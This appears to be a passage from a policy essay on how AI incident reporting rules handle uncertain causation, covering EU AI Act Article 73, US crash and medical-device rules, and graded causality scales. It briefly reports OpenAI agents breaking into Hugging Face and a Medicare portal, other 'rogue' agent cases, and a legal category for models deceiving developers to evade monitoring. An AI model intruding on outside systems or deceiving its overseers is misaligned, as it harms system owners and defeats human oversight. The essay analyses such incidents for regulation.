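None of these studies counted deaths, so for a death after a chatbot's reply they leave the probability of necessity (PN) anywhere from 0 to 1. A trial that could narrow this range would need roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year to detect even a doubling of the American suicide rate, which is about 14 per 100,000 a year. No ethics board would allow researchers to assign people to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But a company introducing a new safeguard could give it to randomly chosen users first and, with users'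 consent, link the results to health records. Companies have enough users for this, though a finding that the safeguard saved lives would also help plaintiffs suing over the deaths of people who had used the old version.

State governments may be able to win without any of this evidence, because consumer-protection law generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public, even if it cannot prove that any one reply caused a death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

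## Deciding which incidents to report

A court rules after both sides have gathered their evidence, but a company may have only days to decide whether to report an incident to a regulator. If a patient has died in a hospital, for example, there may not yet be an autopsy, an interview with the doctor or a log. A reporting rule therefore has to specify how strongly someone must suspect that the AI system caused the harm, and existing rules differ widely on this.

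### Why a report needs less proof than a lawsuit

A needless report mostly wastes staff time, whereas a mistaken verdict makes a defendant pay for a death it did not cause. Failing to report a real cause can let the same error continue in other hospitals. The threshold F/(F + M) is therefore much lower for reports than for verdicts. If missing a real cause is 19 times as bad as filing a needless report, a 5% chance that the label caused the death is enough to justify a report.

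*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats of past harms, discovering new risks and estimating risks for insurers. Most of these uses require many reports but still work if some are wrong.

Suppose that in one year, 500 people in a country die within a month of being labeled low-risk. In 400 of these cases, a doctor can rule out that the label played a role, for example because the patient died in a car crash. In each of another 90 cases, there is a 20% chance that the label caused the death, and in each of the other ten, a 70% chance. We would expect the label to have caused 25 deaths, 18 among the 90 and seven among the ten.

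| What the rule requires companies to report | Reports | Deaths the label caused | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every death within a month of a low-risk label | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Deaths the label may have caused | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Deaths the label more probably than not caused | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The last rule produces the most accurate reports but misses 18 of the 25 deaths. With the middle rule, an analyst might notice that 40 of the 100 patients had fainted, compared with 5% of all patients labeled low-risk. That difference could point to a fault that can't be seen in any single doubtful case, such as the language model leaving fainting out of its summaries. It would not prove the fault, since people who faint may die more often whatever their label, but engineers could use it to choose which cases to replay.

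A needless report still carries some risk for the company that files it. The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which discusses the reporting template for general-purpose models. But a family's lawyer may ask for the report, and journalists may count it against the company.

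### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

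| Kind of incident | When the provider must report | Final deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights | Immediately | 2 days |
| Other serious incidents | Once it establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one | 15 days |

The developer would have to report the triage patient's death once it learned that she had gone home with a wrong label and died. Those facts alone are grounds for suspicion, and suspicion would be enough to require a report.

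The final ten-day deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident", but an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. A provider that has not accepted that it did could argue that the ten days have not begun. A regulator would probably reject that argument, because it would defeat the purpose of a duty based on suspicion, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

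#### The draft guidance and the courtroom standard

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an incident as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without the incident. The draft adds in brackets "or reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". The main clause is the but-for test, and "more probable" resembles the standard of proof in American and English civil courts.

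A developer that puts the probability of causation at 40% clearly suspects a link, so the Act requires it to report a death, even though the stricter reading of the draft guidance would not. Guidance can't override the Act, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could use that reading as a justification.

In the triage case, the investigators' estimate of 50% to 70% only just meets the "more probable" test, and they reached it after reading the logs and interviewing the doctor. Before that, the probability could have been anything from 0 to 1, so a developer could have said it had no basis for calling causation more probable than not. This is a flaw in a reporting rule, because the duty to report is weakest when the developer knows least and an inquiry would be most useful.

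The words "in its concrete form" favor the opposite conclusion. If the patient's disease was untreatable, she would have died under either label, but with a high-risk label she would have died on a ward, perhaps days later. If that counts as a different death, the label caused her death if the doctor followed it, and the probability that it did is 70% whether or not the disease was treatable.

One of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition "which otherwise would have been easily identified". The example assumes that the doctor would have found the condition without the system's error, which investigators usually do not know. It shows that an indirect link through a doctor is enough, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* also notes, but it does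 not help a developer that cannot tell what the doctor would have found.

The draft also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A doctor who trusts a wrong label is hardly making an unexpected error, but a developer could blame the death on a careless examination or on a nurse who typed in the wrong pulse. Deciding whether the exclusion applies requires working out why the patient died, which the report was supposed to get authorities to investigate.

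#### When the duty begins

The Act required the European Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the test for causation could still change.

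The duty's start date is also complicated. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Article 73. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026.

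Article 73 therefore formally applies already, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet. The most natural reading is that no developer has to report under it until December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

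The triage developer may not have to report deaths under Article 73. If its software is a medical device, as software that guides treatment often is, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires a report when a causal link is "reasonably possible". A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. The regulation is thus closer to credulous attribution than the Commission's draft is. Cases like the draft's example of a low-risk patient may also rarely fall under Article 73, which the example is meant to explain.

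### Rules that require less causation

American regulators of automated driving avoid the counterfactual almost entirely. The 2025 version of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash-reporting order covers certain crashes on public roads, including those that kill someone or send someone to the hospital. A company must report such a crash if its automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and nobody has to decide whether the system caused the crash or whether a human driver would have avoided it.

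The 30 seconds matter because a system may switch itself off just before impact. In an investigation of Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles, the regulator found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision, on average. A rule that covered only systems engaged at the moment of impact would have missed many of those crashes.

A trigger like this guarantees a report, but the report may be incomplete. Cruise had to report its San Francisco crash whatever it thought about causation, but it left out of its first reports that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

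A hospital could copy this rule by reporting every death within a month of a low-risk label. It could find those deaths in its records without asking what any doctor was thinking. In the example of 500 deaths, though, 475 of the reports would be about deaths the label did not cause.

The American rule for medical devices lies between these approaches. A manufacturer must report, even without proof of causation, when it has information that reasonably suggests that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. It need not report if someone qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not do so. The rule also counts user error as one of the ways a device can contribute to harm, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting by attributing the harm to a user's mistake.

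Some rules cover events that harmed nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calls an event an AI incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard if it is only potentially harmful. A wrong low-risk label that a nurse notices and corrects is a hazard. No harm occurred, so there is no probability of necessity (PN) to estimate. The relevant quantity is closer to the probability of sufficiency (PS), the chance that such a label would kill a patient if nobody caught it.

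California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires much more. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), it defines reportable "critical safety incidents" the same way as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

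The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if they injure no one. Developers that sign it must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days, and all the deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

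The table orders the rules roughly by how much causation they demand.

| Rule | Causal link required | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of a hazard | The system could cause harm | No |
| US order on automated driving | None, if the system was engaged shortly before the crash | Yes |
| US rule for medical devices | The device may have caused or contributed to the harm | Not for some malfunctions |
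| EU rule for medical devices | A link is reasonably possible | Not always |
| Article 73, for a death | The provider suspects a link | Yes |
| Article 73, for most other harms | A link is reasonably likely | Yes |
| Draft guidance, on its stricter reading | The harm would more probably than not have been absent | Yes |
| SB 53, for three of its four categories | The model or its theft led to the harm | Yes |

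The OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report incidents, but lawmakers can use them in rules that do. A rule can have a loose standard for causation and still cover only some kinds of systems. The crash order covers only vehicles, and SB 53 would not apply to the triage system unless it involved an advanced general-purpose model.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face fell into the gap between these rules. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, Arnold and Llerena note that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. Nobody doubted that OpenAI's agents had broken in, but the attack injured no one, and Arnold and Llerena explain that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They argue that a law should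 not require a company to have such information before reporting, because the purpose of a report is to produce it.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Soon afterward, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

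*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. The Commission would probably not have needed to ask for the number if the reporting rules were working well.

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide what, when and how to report after such breakouts.

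Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Establishing that the agent had entered the portal did not require knowing what would have happened otherwise, so an uncertain counterfactual can't explain the delay.

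A rule that requires reports only of serious harm could easily miss a breach with minor effects. A rule based on what the system did, such as entering an outside computer without permission, would cover that breach, and the reporting deadline could run from the day the company discovered the intrusion. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This extension would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and no one would have to determine what the agents intended.

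### Too many reports and too few

Loose reporting triggers can overwhelm regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration receives over two million reports on medical devices a year, too many for any staff to investigate each one closely. In its draft guidance, the Commission likewise warns that authorities could receive a flow of information that requires no action if reporting doesn't focus on serious incidents. If a regulator has time to read only 50 of the 100 reports in the earlier example, it may miss the pattern among patients who fainted.

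Report counts can also mislead when nobody knows how often people use a system. Suppose there are 20 reports about one triage system that issued a million low-risk labels, and five about another that issued 100,000. The second system has a quarter as many reports but 2.5 times the rate. Regulators could avoid this mistake by requiring developers to state how many labels their systems issued.

Even a rate depends on how well a company detects incidents. When American regulators first published data from the crash order in June 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers. Similarly, OpenAI may have published 19 cases while another company published none because OpenAI looked harder, so the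 difference does not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more.

Under Article 73, the provider judges whether a causal link is likely, which gives it an incentive not to investigate. A provider that never replays the triage software may never find evidence of a link. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with laws that require a report only if a risk assessment finds something, since a company can then carry out fewer or weaker assessments.

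The triage developer is also badly placed to judge. It can rerun the software, but the hospital has access to the patient's record, the discharge log and the doctor. The draft guidance expects a hospital that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider, here the developer, within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider does not respond within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's duties. These rules help if the hospital suspects the software, but a hospital worried that its own doctor made a mistake may prefer not to raise the matter.

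A company is less likely to remain unaware of incidents if others can report them to it. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers that sign the code of practice must monitor news, research and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents. A regulator could also treat a missing log as a reason to report, so that a company could not avoid the duty by failing to keep records.

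### Grading the causal link

A company that must choose between "caused" and "did not cause" often cannot answer honestly. Drug-safety monitors faced this problem long ago and use graded labels instead. The World Health Organization developed a six-grade scale with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its drug-monitoring work. The table paraphrases five of the grades and omits the one for cases still awaiting data.

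| Grade | Evidence about a drug | Comparable evidence in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it fades when the patient stops the drug | The doctor recorded a plan to admit her, changed it because of the label, and an autopsy shows a treatable disease |
| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely | The doctor says he relied on the label, and most patients with this disease recover under treatment |
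| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the reaction | She died after a wrong label, and nobody has yet interviewed the doctor |
| Unlikely | The timing is improbable and other explanations are plausible | The doctor appears to have signed the discharge before the label appeared |
| Not assessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it | The hospital has lost the log, nobody performed an autopsy, and the doctor cannot remember |

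The last grade, "not assessable", is especially useful because it separates cases that can't be resolved from those not yet investigated. A regulator that sees many "not assessable" cases from one hospital can ask why its records are so often missing, even if it never learns what caused the deaths.

Doctors sometimes give a patient a drug again to see whether a reaction returns. If it does, they raise the grade for how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The nearest equivalent for software is replaying the input. Engineers can show that the same input produces the same wrong label, but they can't repeat the patient's care to see whether a correct label would have prevented the death. A successful replay should therefore raise the grade for "the fault caused the label" but not for "the label caused the death", and a report form should have a separate grade for each.

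The grades can't replace probabilities, because two experts can grade the same case differently, and "possible" might mean 5% to one and 45% to another. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre itself warns that grading cannot prove a connection or turn uncertainty into certainty. When investigators have bounds, they should report them with the grade. In the triage case, they could write "probable, 50% to 70%", so the regulator can see that the evidence barely reaches the civil standard of proof.

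### Reporting in stages

A grade can change as evidence arrives, so the first report does not have to be right. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Under the code of practice, developers update their first report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis.

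Each stage can have its own threshold. The triage developer could report the death as "possible" within ten days, before the autopsy results arrive. The regulator could then ask other hospitals about similar cases, which takes little effort, and wait for stronger evidence before ordering the software off the market. But regulators cannot always wait for the final report, because Article 73 gives them seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

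Governments also have to decide when to involve other countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that no operational criteria exist for when an incident should go beyond national authorities, and they propose eight. A government could apply such criteria to an incident like the Hugging Face attack after the first report, once it knows more than the company did at the time of filing.

Staged reports work only if people treat the first one as provisional. If newspapers count every case rated "possible" as a death caused by AI, companies will delay reporting until they can rate the case "unlikely". GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which would protect companies from some of the consequences if they report early and candidly. The protection should not extend to the final report, because a company could then avoid penalties for any harm by admitting to it.

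### Preserving the evidence

A provider that discovers a fatal error will want to repair it immediately, but the repair may destroy the only version of the system that investigators could use to find out what happened. Article 73 addresses this by requiring the provider to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

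The draft guidance lists changes that may count as altering the system:

- updating the software, replacing hardware or changing settings in the parts involved in the incident;
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- modifying log files, sensor data or the algorithms that make decisions.

The provider has to inform the authorities of such a change, but the article does not require it to wait for their permission. This is sensible for a triage system still in use, since leaving a known fault in place to preserve evidence could kill another patient. But a provider could comply by sending a message and installing the repair a minute later. A better rule would require it to first save a working copy of the old version and everything needed to replay the case. The hospital could then use the repaired system while investigators studied the copy.

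The ban also doesn't protect the system until someone is investigating an incident, and ordinary logs may have expired by then. The AI Act separately requires providers and hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed that requirement. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers of the most advanced models must preserve.

The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This stronger power applies to the systems the Office supervises, which include many that run on their developer's own general-purpose model. If the triage developer instead rents a language model from another company, Article 73 stops the developer from altering its own system but does not clearly stop the other company from retiring the model. The developer would need a contract,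 signed before any death occurred, that lets it preserve the model version involved.
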